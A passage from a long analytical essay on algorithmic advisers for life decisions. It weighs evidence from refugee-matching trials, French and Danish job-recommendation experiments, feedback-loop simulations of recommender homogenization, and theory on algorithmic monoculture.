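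Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who developed the related tool for refugees, replied with a different check on American data in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They looked at refugees whom an agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. Their original backtest had predicted a gain of 13 percentage points in employment. On the same data, the version of the new check that used no predictions gave a gain of 14 points, but with a 95% interval from just below zero to 29. On newer data it gave 4 points, again with an interval that included zero. These results suggest that the winner's curse did not create the whole gain, but they leave its size very uncertain. The check also relies on the agency having placed refugees more or less at random. Express Entry immigrants choose where to live, so it would not settle the question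 for Canada.

### A randomised trial in Switzerland

The best evidence that such predictions can help comes from Switzerland, where the government decides which of the 26 cantons a refugee will live in. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 cases, each a refugee or a refugee family, that officials placed between January 2020 and June 2023. For a randomly chosen half of the cases, GeoMatch recommended a canton where it predicted good employment prospects. For the rest, the system drew a canton at random under the same quotas. Officials followed about 97% of the recommendations, and neither they nor the refugees knew which method had produced each one.

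Over the next three years, adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 4.33. The gain was 3.9 points for people placed in 2022 and 2023, with no clear effect for those placed in 2020 and 2021. Bansak and colleagues attribute the difference to the pandemic, because the early models were trained on labour market data from before it. This explanation is plausible, and they had warned of the problem before they saw the results, but they had not planned to compare years.

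By the end of the third year, the algorithm had raised individual employment by 4.6 points, while the original Swiss backtest had predicted 11. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the trial used stricter quotas and gave the algorithm fewer facts about each person. For the later arrivals, the version in use predicted a gain of 3.0 points, and the actual gain was 3.9. Such predictions can therefore be useful, even if backtests are an unreliable guide to how much they will help.

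The trial doesn't show that advice would work in Canada. Swiss officials generally do not consider refugees' preferences, and the law restricts moves between cantons, so the trial tested the forecasts but not whether people would act on them. Staff at an American resettlement agency have also used the tool since 2023, according to the Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch*.

### How the advice would return as data

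Ferwerda and colleagues intend the Canadian tool to be retrained as data on new arrivals come in. If it sent several hundred accountants to one mid-sized region, they might compete for the same jobs and earn less than predicted, or they might attract employers and earn more. Ferwerda and colleagues say the effect could be positive or negative and leave it out of the backtest, but they expect retraining to correct the recommendations if a region stops being a good match.

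The model would be slow to correct its advice. Someone who arrived in January 2016 completed a first full calendar year in Canada at the end of 2017, and that year's income appeared in the 2019 release of the immigration database. With a similar delay, about three more years of arrivals could receive the old advice before any crowding appeared in the model's data. The Swiss developers retrained their models roughly every three months, but each outcome still took three years. The first people in the trial could not supply a complete outcome until early 2023, a few months before the trial ended, so it hardly tested what happens when an algorithm learns from its own placements. It also didn't test crowding, because each canton received the same number of people from both groups.

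New arrivals also change the immigrant community that later ones join. Research from the Immigration Policy Lab found that refugees in Switzerland were more likely to enter the labour market if officials placed them near many people from their own country. Workers at the same company often shared a nationality or language, which suggests that people heard about jobs through their neighbours. A recommendation could therefore be partly self-fulfilling, because early followers form a network that raises later followers' earnings. The effect seems modest, though. Bansak and colleagues cite an estimate that a 10% larger network raises the chance of employment after three years by about 0.3 percentage points.

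Retraining could also correct the original error about local advantages. People who move because of a recommendation are less likely to have a job or relatives waiting, so their incomes show what someone like Priya could earn in the region. But if developers simply add these people to the old records, the correction may take a long time. Suppose accountants with local ties earn $60,000 in a region, while those without ties earn $45,000 there and $50,000 in Toronto. A model based mainly on people with ties would recommend the region to Priya, costing her $5,000 a year. As more people without ties followed the recommendation, the region's average income would fall, but it would stay above $50,000 until they outnumbered people with ties by two to one. As with the parenthood adviser, the average could be correct and the advice still bad unless developers knew who had followed a recommendation.

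A region that the tool never recommends to accountants may receive fewer of them, which would leave less data for correcting a prediction that is too low. This is a milder form of the selective labels problem, because many immigrants will ignore the advice and settle there anyway. The risk is greatest where data are already scarce. In the backtest, the 48 regions outside the four most popular had about 3,900 people in total, an average of roughly 80 each over two years. The models were trained on a larger set of immigrants, but that set might still have included only a handful of accountants in a small region.

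### Advice that spreads people out

The tool could also produce more data on some of these regions by sending people to places they would otherwise have overlooked. In the simulation with 15% compliance and 25 acceptable regions, people shifted mildly from the largest destinations to mid-sized ones. About 15% of those who had chosen one of the four most popular regions would have gone elsewhere. The size of this shift mostly reflects the assumed compliance rate, and its direction comes from the predictions. When the simulation ignored preferences altogether, more people moved to some of the smaller regions.

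A single adviser used by everyone doesn't have to make people's choices more alike. Without it, newcomers already rely on the reputations of a few famous cities, which are much the same for an accountant and a welder. The tool gives each of them a different list of places. It could still bunch similar people together, with accountants in one region and welders in another, even as immigrants overall became more spread out. Counting total arrivals in each region wouldn't reveal this, so developers would also need to count arrivals by occupation and nationality.

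Spreading immigrants across the country may suit the government better than the person moving. Canada has tried to encourage settlement outside the largest cities, and Ferwerda and colleagues note that developers could add quotas for each region. With quotas, developers could limit crowding without waiting years for tax records. But if Priya's best region were full, the tool would have to recommend her second best, and she could reasonably expect it to show her the reason.

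### What earnings leave out

The tool predicts Priya's income in her first full year, not whether she will be glad she moved. That income is easy to measure and matters to most people, but it is only one part of what she will value after the move. Ferwerda and colleagues say users should know this, because the recommended region may not be best for their other goals or even for their long-term earnings.

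Suppose Priya earns $10,000 more in a northern mining town than she would have in Toronto, but has no friends there and dreads each winter. Her tax return would count as evidence for the recommendation, and the retrained model would recommend the town to more people like her. If she earned less than predicted but came to love the lakes and the slower pace, her tax return would count as evidence against it. The income forecasts could stay accurate for years while the people who followed the recommendations became more or less happy with their moves.

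The Canadian pilot asks people about their preferences first, but that only partly solves this problem. Priya, who has never lived far from her parents, might say that earnings matter most to her and feel differently after two years abroad. Neither the questionnaire, which she answers before moving, nor her tax return would record that change.

The government could use the same records to measure whether people stay, but staying is an unreliable sign of satisfaction because people also stay when moving is expensive or their children have settled at school. In the Swiss trial, the algorithm made no detectable difference to how many people left their first canton, but this reveals little about their satisfaction because the law restricted such moves. Ferwerda and colleagues also left out anyone who never filed a tax return while living in Canada, so their data could be missing people who hated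 the place and went home within months.

Ferwerda and colleagues recommend a randomised trial in Canada that would measure satisfaction as well as income. Researchers could survey people again several years after the move to check whether those who earned more because of the advice were also more likely to be glad they had followed it.

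## Job recommendations at the French public employment service

A job recommender has to consider whether an employer will hire the applicant, which the Canadian tool's income forecasts leave aside. Suppose Claire has worked in warehouses around Lyon for ten years and would love to be a florist. Ranking vacancies by how much she would like them might put a flower shop first, even if dozens of trained florists were applying, while ranking them by her chance of being hired would probably send her to another warehouse. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, tested both kinds of ranking, and several combinations, with France Travail, the French public employment service.

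### A score for liking and a score for hiring

The liking score compares what people told France Travail they wanted with what each vacancy offers. It is a weighted average of ten criteria, each scored from 0 to 1. Occupation and occupational skills each carry about a third of the weight, distance a tenth and pay less than 7%. The flower shop would therefore score highly for Claire only if she had told the service she wanted to be a florist.

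France Travail chose these weights, which may not match what people care about. When the researchers estimated weights from the vacancies that transport and logistics workers applied for, distance mattered about as much as occupation.

The hiring score comes from a neural network trained on 66,914 hires from 2019. For each person hired, training pushes the score of the job they got above the scores of other vacancies. The researchers then used records of past applications to convert the scores into chances of being hired.

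The two scores rank vacancies very differently. In a comparison covering about 60,000 transport and logistics workers and 19,000 vacancies, the vacancy with a worker's best hiring score ranked, on average, 2,027th by liking score, and the one with the best liking score ranked 4,403rd by hiring score. The typical chance of being hired was 6% for the vacancy with the best hiring score and 2% for the one with the best liking score.

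### How to combine them

Bied and colleagues use a model of job search to derive the best way to combine a job's appeal with the chance of getting it. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so an unlikely job must be more attractive to be worth applying for. If each application takes Claire an hour, she needs ten hours on average to get hired when her chance of success is 10%, and 50 hours when it is 2%. She applies when the job's appeal exceeds this effort plus the value of continuing to look elsewhere.

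Claire's decision to apply shows that applying seems worthwhile to her, but not how much she stands to gain. To estimate the gain, the researchers assume that people's tastes follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve around an average. If *a* is the chance that Claire applies for a vacancy and *p* is her chance of being hired if she does, the value of showing her the vacancy is proportional to *p* × −ln(1 − *a*).

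Suppose she has a 50% chance of applying to the flower shop and a 2% chance of being hired if she does. For a warehouse job, the figures are 10% and 11%. The warehouse job is slightly more likely to lead to a hire, at 1.1% against 1.0%. But the formula scores the flower shop higher, at 0.0139 against 0.0116, because her eagerness to apply suggests she would gain more from the flower shop job.

People apply for fewer than 1% of the vacancies a recommender shows them. At such low application rates, −ln(1 − *a*) is almost equal to *a*, so the best ranking is nearly the same as ranking by the chance that a person will both apply and be hired. This still requires predicting which vacancies people will apply for, which neither original score was designed to do.

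### Two experiments by email

In March 2022 the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 enrolled by opening a list of ten vacancies. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings. One ordered vacancies by liking score and another by hiring score. The other three kept the top 25%, 50% or 75% of a pool of vacancies by hiring score, then ordered those by liking score.

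The researchers recorded clicks, applications and hires, and asked people to rate the first two vacancies out of ten. The 50% mixture did best on ratings and clicks. Compared with the liking score, its average rating was 0.24 points higher, up from about 4.2, and its click rate was 0.64 percentage points higher, up from 4.2%. Its lead over the hiring score was smaller, and the difference in clicks was well within the margin of error. Differences in applications were too small to be clear, and only three people were hired for a recommended job. The experiment therefore gives better evidence against using the liking score alone than for any particular mixture.

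For the second experiment, the researchers trained one system to predict applications and another, VADORE.2, to predict hires while taking into account the application forecasts and the separate parts of the liking score. In June 2023 they invited 150,000 people, of whom 30,973 enrolled, and tested six rankings. Compared with the liking score, VADORE.2 raised the application rate by 0.29 percentage points and the application-based ranking raised it by 0.38, each roughly doubling the rate.

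Hires were again too rare for a reliable direct comparison, so Bied and colleagues used the results to estimate the chances of applying and of being hired for each recommended vacancy. The last column gives the value of each ranking's recommendations under the formula, as a share of their estimate of the highest possible value.

| Ranking based on | Chance of applying | Chance of a hire after applying | Share of best possible value |
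|---|---|---|---|
| Liking score | 0.25% | 0.43% | 24% |
| Past hires, boosted trees | 0.49% | 1.14% | 61% |
| Past hires, neural network | 0.44% | 1.38% | 63% |
| Mixture of VADORE.2 and liking | 0.55% | 1.54% | 73% |
| Past applications | 0.68% | 1.36% | 83% |
| VADORE.2 | 0.60% | 1.87% | 91% |

Forecasting what people will apply for therefore seems to help considerably. The exact percentages are less reliable, because a hire rate of about one in 10,000 recommendations implies only about 30 hires. The researchers also built the "best possible" ranking partly from the scores of the systems they were judging, which may have inflated VADORE.2's results.

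The estimated chances of being hired are also lower than in earlier records. In the 2019 data that the researchers used to convert scores into chances, 4.4% of applications led to a hire, but the estimate for recommended vacancies in 2023 was below 2% under every ranking. The job market may have changed, and some hires may be missing from the records. People who find a vacancy themselves may also know something about their chances that the records omit, like the immigrants to Canada who settled where they already had a job.

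Neither experiment had a group that received no recommendations, so the results can show which list produced more applications, but not whether the emails helped anyone find work sooner.

### When 100 people apply for ten jobs

All these rankings treat each person separately. Suppose ten vacancies, with one opening each, usually attract two applicants each, so every applicant has a 50% chance. A recommender trained on those applications then shows the vacancies to 100 new people, and each applies for one. If they spread out evenly, ten people compete for each job and each has only a 10% chance. If they all apply for the vacancy at the top of the list, one person gets a job and the other nine vacancies go unfilled.

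The usual 20 applicants also lose out. If they apply alongside the 100 newcomers and everyone spreads out evenly, each job has 12 applicants, and the usual applicants' chance of being hired falls from 50% to about 8%. There are still only ten hires, so the recommendations have changed who gets the jobs without increasing employment.

Bied and colleagues deliberately left this congestion out of their model. Congestion probably mattered little in their second experiment, which produced 1,752 applications across a whole region, but it could matter a great deal if France Travail sent similar lists to everyone.

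Crowding does occur on Timee, a Japanese app for one-off shifts. Workers save the kinds of job they like, and the app notifies them when a shift comes up. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, found that a recommender designed to maximise saves concentrated on popular jobs that offered few shifts, while other employers could not fill their shifts. In simulations based on Timee's data, 57.6% of active job seekers found work in each round under that design, compared with 70.0% when the recommender took account of unfilled shifts.

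Sekiya and colleagues then introduced the new design in one prefecture, Aomori, for a month in early 2026, using neighbouring Iwate for comparison. Matches between workers and shifts increased. With only one prefecture on each side, something else in Aomori could have contributed, but the result agrees with the simulation. Taking a single shift is also a much smaller change than switching careers.

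### Spillovers to other job seekers

The best evidence on congestion in ordinary job search comes from a Danish trial with 92,098 people who were receiving unemployment benefits in March 2019, reported in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022). The trial used the official job search site, which participants had to visit every week. One group saw suggestions for other occupations, a second saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen, a third saw both, and a control group saw only general information about the site.

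The researchers also varied the share of people who received advice, setting it at zero in ten municipalities, 60% in 44 and 90% in another 44. Because people look for work across municipal boundaries, the researchers calculated the share for each municipality and its neighbours together.

The occupational suggestions and the vacancy counts each raised working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year in regions where fewer than half of job seekers received advice. In regions where more than three-quarters received it, advised people did about as well as the control group. A comparison that ignored these regional differences found that, after a year, the vacancy counts had raised earnings by only 1.9% and the suggestions had no clear effect.

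In areas where most people received advice, advised job seekers applied for occupations where they faced more competition from one another, since people with similar profiles had received similar suggestions. The control group was not harmed and may have gained slightly, because it faced less competition from advised people. In the example of the ten vacancies, the usual applicants suffer because the newcomers want the same jobs. The Danish result suggests that advice can also draw competitors away from people who don't receive it.

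The 9% gain in earnings is a little surprising, because the occupational suggestions raised the share of applications sent to suggested occupations by only 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5%. It's hard to see how such a small shift could have that effect, although people may also have chosen better vacancies within each occupation. Most participants lived in areas where well over half of job seekers received advice, so the largest estimates also depend on a minority of the sample. The evidence that the benefit shrinks as more people receive advice is more convincing than the exact figures.

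Other kinds of help can also harm people who do not receive them. In *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, Gautier, Muller and colleagues studied an earlier Danish programme for unemployed people. Nonparticipants in the regions that introduced it found jobs more slowly than before, relative to workers elsewhere. The comparison between regions was not itself randomised, and the programme was not online advice. Still, the study shows why a trial that compares participants only with nonparticipants in the same region can overstate a programme's benefit, since part of the gap may come from the programme slowing nonparticipants' job searches.

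The Danish trial suggests a problem for recommenders that learn from their users. Developers who test such a system on a small share of job seekers might correctly measure a large benefit, then see most of that benefit disappear when everyone uses the system.

### Who follows the suggestions

People also differ in how they respond to the same suggestion. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, August 2026) reports an experiment with 52,465 French job seekers. The researchers used earlier surveys and administrative records to predict each person's beliefs about the job market. They identified a large group of pessimists, who underestimated their chances of finding work, expected little from searching harder and would accept low wages.

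Some participants received suggestions for occupations close to their preferred one. Among people with accurate or favourable beliefs, the suggestions raised applications to advertised vacancies by 11% and to the suggested occupations by 21%. The increase came mainly from people who already saw opportunities outside their usual occupation. Their beliefs hardly changed, so the suggestions seem to have reminded them of options they already considered plausible. But the extra applications did not measurably improve their chances of finding work.

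Pessimists largely ignored the suggested occupations, but their chances of finding work still improved. They sent more spontaneous applications (to employers that had not advertised a job), and more of them ended up on fixed-term contracts.

Some pessimists did better with a different message, which encouraged them to search harder and aim for better pay in the occupations they were already considering. Those who had been searching little became 2.9 percentage points more likely to find work. Those who had been willing to accept low wages became 5.3 points more likely to take a job paying more than their original minimum.

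Crépon and colleagues randomised the messages but not the beliefs, so people may have ignored the suggestions because of something other than pessimism, such as their health, savings or local job market. Whatever its cause, the pattern matters for the next training set. Suppose a service suggests a new occupation to 100 confident people and 100 pessimists, and 20 confident people but only five pessimists apply. Confident people then supply 80% of the new applications, although they received half of the suggestions.

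A model trained on those applications would learn to suggest new occupations mainly to people already open to them. It could also misidentify who had benefited, because in the French experiment the suggestions led to more applications from people whose job prospects did not measurably improve, and few from the pessimists, whose prospects did.

### How clicks, applications and hires return to the model

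Recommendations produce clicks, applications and hires at different rates. From 10,000 recommendations by VADORE.2, developers could expect several hundred clicks, about 60 applications and one hire. Clicks arrive within days, so it is tempting to retrain on them often, but they also depend on what the system displays. In the French experiments, people saw two vacancies first, then three more, and had to open another page for the remaining five. They were more likely to click a vacancy near the top, whatever its merits.

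Hires seem closer to what job seekers want, but the way a model learns from them can hide crowding. The French hiring score is trained on people who found jobs, comparing the vacancy each person filled with others chosen at random, most of which the person had never applied for. In the example of the ten vacancies, ten people are hired both before and after the recommender sends 100 more applicants, so the training data would contain ten successes each time and leave out most of the rejected applicants.

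Developers have some ways to notice the problem. The French model uses the number of recent applications for a vacancy as an input, and the later step that converts scores into chances includes unsuccessful applications. Refitting that step would lower the forecasts but not change the model's ranking of vacancies.

The Danish suggestions could reinforce themselves more directly. Altmann and colleagues counted which occupations unemployed people had moved into between 2013 and 2016, and drew the suggestions from the five most common moves out of each occupation. The list was fixed during the trial, but suppose a service updated it every year. If 105 warehouse workers had become drivers and 100 had become cleaners, driving might take the last place on the list ahead of cleaning. Ten more people might then become drivers the next year because of the suggestion, which would widen a gap that had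 arisen by chance. The count would include everyone who made each move, whether or not they did well.

The French researchers retrained their original hiring model on newer data before the second experiment. The first experiment had led to only three hires, so its recommendations can hardly have affected that data. The first experiment influenced the second set of recommendations mainly because the researchers studied its results and designed new systems. The experiments therefore show how researchers deliberately tested and redesigned their systems, but not what would happen if a model were repeatedly retrained on data shaped by its own recommendations.

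### Applications, jobs and careers

A recommender that raises the application rate has changed what people do, but the extra applications may not lead to jobs, as apparently happened with the more confident French job seekers. Other trials provide stronger evidence about employment. Belot, Kircher and Muller, in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, randomly offered long-term unemployed people in the UK suggestions for alternative occupations. Among people who searched at least once, the advice increased the chances of finding a stable job and of reaching a set level of total earnings. The Danish trial also followed hours and earnings for a year.

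These outcomes are better evidence about careers than clicks are, but a year of earnings could come from a job that someone leaves soon afterwards, or from the same kind of work as before. The French liking score usually favours the occupation a person has asked for, so many of its recommendations would not involve a life transition. The Danish and British suggestions are more relevant because they point people towards different occupations.

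None of these trials measured how people later valued their work. Bied and colleagues describe their best ranking as the one that maximises job seekers' welfare, but they infer how much people like a job from whether they apply for it. That inference is reasonable if Claire is choosing between two warehouse jobs. If she is considering floristry, her application shows how the job appeals to someone who has never done it. Like Priya's tax return, the record of Claire's hire would not show whether she was later glad of the change, and it would be the same even if she quit after two weeks.

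## Simulated recommender users who grow alike

A simulation makes it easy to study what happens when a recommender is repeatedly retrained on choices it has already influenced, which the French researchers did not do. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 people choosing from a growing catalogue of items, such as films, while a recommender learned from their choices. Repeated retraining made the choices more alike than good advice would have.

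### How the simulated people choose

Each simulated person has 20 numbers describing their tastes, and each item has 20 describing its attributes. The computer draws both at random, making some tastes much more common than others. An item's value to a person, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the sum of each taste multiplied by the matching attribute, apart from a tiny random variation. Chaney and colleagues call this value the person's true utility, and it never changes. People know roughly 98% of it before they choose, but the recommender has no access to it and has to infer their tastes from past choices.

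Ten new items appear in every round, and everyone picks one item they have not picked before. Because people favor items higher on their list, the simulation multiplies each item's expected utility by *n*^(−0.8), where *n* is its position, so an item in second place counts for only 57% of its value. Someone would therefore choose a film with an expected utility of 0.5 at the top of the list over one with 0.8 in second place, because 0.8 × 0.57 is about 0.46. The recommender then treats her choice as evidence of her taste.

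Chaney and colleagues compared four realistic recommenders. One ranks items by popularity. Content filtering matches an item's attributes to a profile learned from the person's earlier choices, and social filtering uses the choices of people in the person's social network. Matrix factorization estimates a small number of hidden factors that explain who chose what. For comparison, the researchers added a recommender that orders items randomly and an ideal one that ranks them by true utility, which no real company could observe.

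They also varied how often the recommender trained. In one version, people saw only new items in random order for 50 rounds, then the recommender trained once and made recommendations for another 50. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

### Similarity compared with ideal advice

The simulation measures how alike two people's choices are with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both people chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. Suppose Ana has watched films A, B, C and D, and Ben has watched C, D, E and F. They share two films out of six, so their index is 0.33. If Ben had watched B, C, D and E instead, they would share three out of five, and the index would be 0.60.

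A high index can result from good recommendations. If Ana and Ben both love westerns, a good recommender will show them both the best westerns, making their choices more alike and their evenings more enjoyable. Comparing them with people who get no recommendations would count this benefit as homogenization, so Chaney and colleagues compared each pair's index with the index the same pair would have under the ideal recommender. If the ideal recommender would give Ana and Ben an index of 0.33 and the actual one gives them 0.60, the excess of 0.27 is similarity that isn't needed to give them what they like.

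The researchers paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar. Separately, they paired users at random to see whether the whole population was growing more alike.

### What repeated retraining did

After a single round of training, similarity rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, all four realistic recommenders pushed similarity above the ideal level, but the random recommender did not. The excess grew over the rounds. Among randomly matched people, ranking by popularity had the largest effect, followed by matrix factorization and social filtering, which were about equal. Content filtering had the smallest effect, though similarity still exceeded the ideal level.

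This extra similarity brought no matching gain in utility. The people who lost the most utility relative to ideal advice had generally become most like their nearest neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a simplified profile describes them poorly. The pattern doesn't prove that growing alike caused the loss. A recommender that misjudged someone's tastes would both serve her badly and group her with the wrong people, so the similarity could be a result of the bad advice.

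Homogenization also differs from concentration on a few popular items. Matrix factorization and content filtering made simulated users about equally alike, but matrix factorization spread their choices less evenly across items. Users can form groups whose members choose the same things without any one item dominating the whole population.

### How much depends on the measure

In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran 400 trials of each recommender. Their results did not match the original exactly, but they also found that repeated training increased homogenization much more than training once.

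The same research group also found that such a result can be fragile. In an early attempt, they had matched people by their true tastes instead of the recommender's estimates of those tastes. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Simulation as Experiment* that this changed one line of code among hundreds but reversed part of the conclusion. Matrix factorization and content filtering now appeared to make people less alike than the ideal recommender did.

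Both results can be correct. Ideal advice gives people with the same tastes many of the same items, so a recommender that estimates tastes wrongly may make their choices less alike, while making the choices of people it wrongly matches more alike. Matching people by the recommender's own estimates may also favour pairs whose recorded choices already overlap. Comparing randomly matched people avoids that problem, and the four realistic recommenders still made users more alike than the ideal one did, so the finding about the whole population is more convincing than the finding about neighbours.

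### When recommendations widen variety

A recommender can broaden each person's choices and still make different people more alike. Suppose Ana watches only westerns and Ben only musicals, until both watch the same three thrillers that a recommender suggested. Each now watches a wider range of films, but their Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between the films they watch, has risen from zero. Winecoff and colleagues describe a simulation by Guy Aridor and co-authors in which recommendations kept individual users' interests from narrowing but made users more similar to one another.

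Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, started with the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the real listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They then simulated two further years in which eight recommenders were retrained every month. They varied the adoption rate, the chance that a person picks from the recommended list instead of choosing unaided.

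On the Amazon data, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average Jaccard index when adoption went from zero to 100%. With one of the three, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased purchases of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced purchases of electrical outlets by 86%. On the Last.fm data, the largest increase in the index was about 15%, and one recommender, which suggests items similar to those a person has already chosen, slightly reduced it. Last.fm users choose from a much larger and more scattered catalogue, so their histories overlap less to begin with.

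These figures compare choices made with and without recommendations, because nobody knows the shoppers' true utilities. Some of the added similarity could therefore come from people finding products that suited them. The doubling shows that a recommender can strongly affect how alike people's choices are, but not that the change was bad for them.

At the end of the two years, simulated people who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied histories, especially on Last.fm. At any given adoption rate, however, each person's consumption became less varied over time. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the feedback loop, but their own assumptions may explain part of it, because consumption also narrowed at an adoption rate of zero, when people used no recommendations. People choosing unaided picked from a set in which 40% of the items were generally popular and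 another 40% came from their own past choices.

Retraining doesn't always increase homogenization. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) reports one simulated setting in which a recommender that learned from its own recommendations made users less alike than one that learned from randomly chosen items. Evidence from real platforms is also mixed. In the experiments that Barlacchi and colleagues review, some recommenders led individuals to try a wider range of items while concentrating overall demand, and others reduced the variety in people's listening.

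Chance can also influence which items become popular. In simulations from *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022), the same item's popularity varied widely between runs because the recommender learned from choices it had affected.

### From films to life transitions

A career recommender could make people's choices more alike in the same way. If developers trained it on applications or job moves, they could retrain it often, because they wouldn't have to wait to find out whether people liked the work.

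An adviser that learns from considered reports would change far more slowly, since 90 rounds of retraining at five years each would take 450 years. The simulated people also kept making choices, and after a single round of training this was enough to return their similarity to the ideal level. Someone who wastes an evening on a bad film can choose again the next day, but Ruth cannot correct a mistaken decision to have a first child that way.

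The simulated people also know almost exactly how much they will like each item, whereas Paul argues that a prospective parent cannot know what parenthood will be like for her. Ruth might therefore rely more heavily on an adviser, which would strengthen the effect. But she would probably also think about the decision for months and talk to her family, which might weaken it.

The ideal baseline is harder to define for life transitions. In the simulation, tastes stay fixed, so each person has one correct ranking of the items. If becoming a parent would change what Ruth cares about, there may be no single correct ranking for her. The simulation also cannot show whether advice makes people's values more alike, because values in it never change.

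The Jaccard index still works for a choice people make only once. It is 1 if two people choose the same option and 0 if they don't, so its average is the chance that a random pair chose the same option. With people spread evenly over four careers, that chance is 25%. If advice moved 70% of them into one career and left 10% in each of the others, the chance would rise to 52%. Nobody could tell how much of that increase was harmful without knowing which careers suited them.

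### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

Only one person can fill each job, whereas any number of simulated people can watch the same film. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that this limit can make monoculture (reliance by many people or institutions on the same algorithm) harmful, even when the algorithm is more accurate than what they used before.

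In the main model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewer or with an algorithm available to both. The interviewers make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each interviewer ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm does better, ranking that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

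If both firms use the algorithm, one hires the outstanding candidate unless the algorithm ranks her last, so she gets a job 85% of the time. If both use interviewers, the first firm to choose hires her 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, it hires an ordinary candidate, and the second firm's interviewer has a 70% chance of choosing her over the remaining ordinary candidate. Her chance of a job is therefore 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70, or 88%. The interviewers do better together because the second can correct the first's mistake.

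Each firm still has a reason to switch to the algorithm. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate, averaged over going first and going second.

| Firm's own choice | Rival uses an interviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | 44% | 40.5% |
| Algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of 44%.

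Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case exists for any level of interviewer accuracy if ranking errors meet two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. A firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but in another, monoculture makes no difference.

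The calculated losses are small. In one example with three candidates, the shared algorithm reduces the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the loss. If the algorithm in the invented example ranked the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time and last 10% of the time, she would get a job 90% of the time, more often than with the two interviewers. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare there.

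Two job seekers choosing between vacancies that can each take only one person are in much the same position as the two firms, so the paradox could affect Claire. It would not affect Ruth's decision in the same way, because having a child does not stop anyone else from having one. If everyone in her position switched to a more accurate adviser, they would get better advice on average, even though it all came from one model. For parenthood, the more serious danger of monoculture comes from what the adviser later learns.

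### Whether the objections to monoculture hold

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture is less harmful than many people suppose, although Raghavan also co-authored the earlier result. The paper concentrates on hiring, and some of its arguments are less convincing when an algorithm advises people about their own lives.

Critics such as Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, worry that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without work however many algorithms the firms use. Someone turned down by one firm may also be next on the list when another firm hires. Separate algorithms can shut people out too, since someone every firm ranks second may get no job.

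This reply depends on a fixed number of jobs, so it doesn't apply to parenthood, which has no such limit. If one adviser wrongly discouraged all single people in their late thirties, nobody else would have to become a parent in their place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion can increase where numbers aren't fixed. Their example is film awards, where every jury could give its prize to the same actor.

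A shared adviser also makes second opinions less useful. Suppose each adviser gives bad advice to one person in five. If their errors are independent, Ruth could cut her risk of bad advice to about 10% by asking three advisers and following the majority. If all three ran on the same model and gave the same answer, her risk would stay at 20%.

Using products from different companies might not solve this, because algorithms trained on overlapping data are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Yet frequent agreement does not prove that they share a fault. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the interpretation of agreement depends on how much one would expect from independent models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If all the questions are equally hard, independent models will both be right or both be wrong 68% of the time.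 If both models always get half the questions right because they are easy, and each gets 60% of the others right, agreement rises to 76% without any added dependence between the models.

Jo and colleagues tested this using 72 language models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Once they accounted for question difficulty, the apparent excess agreement shrank substantially, and some of it became slightly negative. But when they compared only OpenAI's models, agreement that might have come from shared training looked like an effect of question difficulty. The excess reappeared as they added models from other companies. Advice about having a child would be even harder to test this way because there is no answer key.

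Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a single algorithm encourages people to game it, and conclude that concerns about people's control over their prospects count both for and against using one. Gaming matters less when the advice is for the person giving the information. An applicant may benefit from tricking an employer's algorithm, but Ruth gains little by tricking an adviser into recommending parenthood. She might still phrase her question to get the answer she wants.

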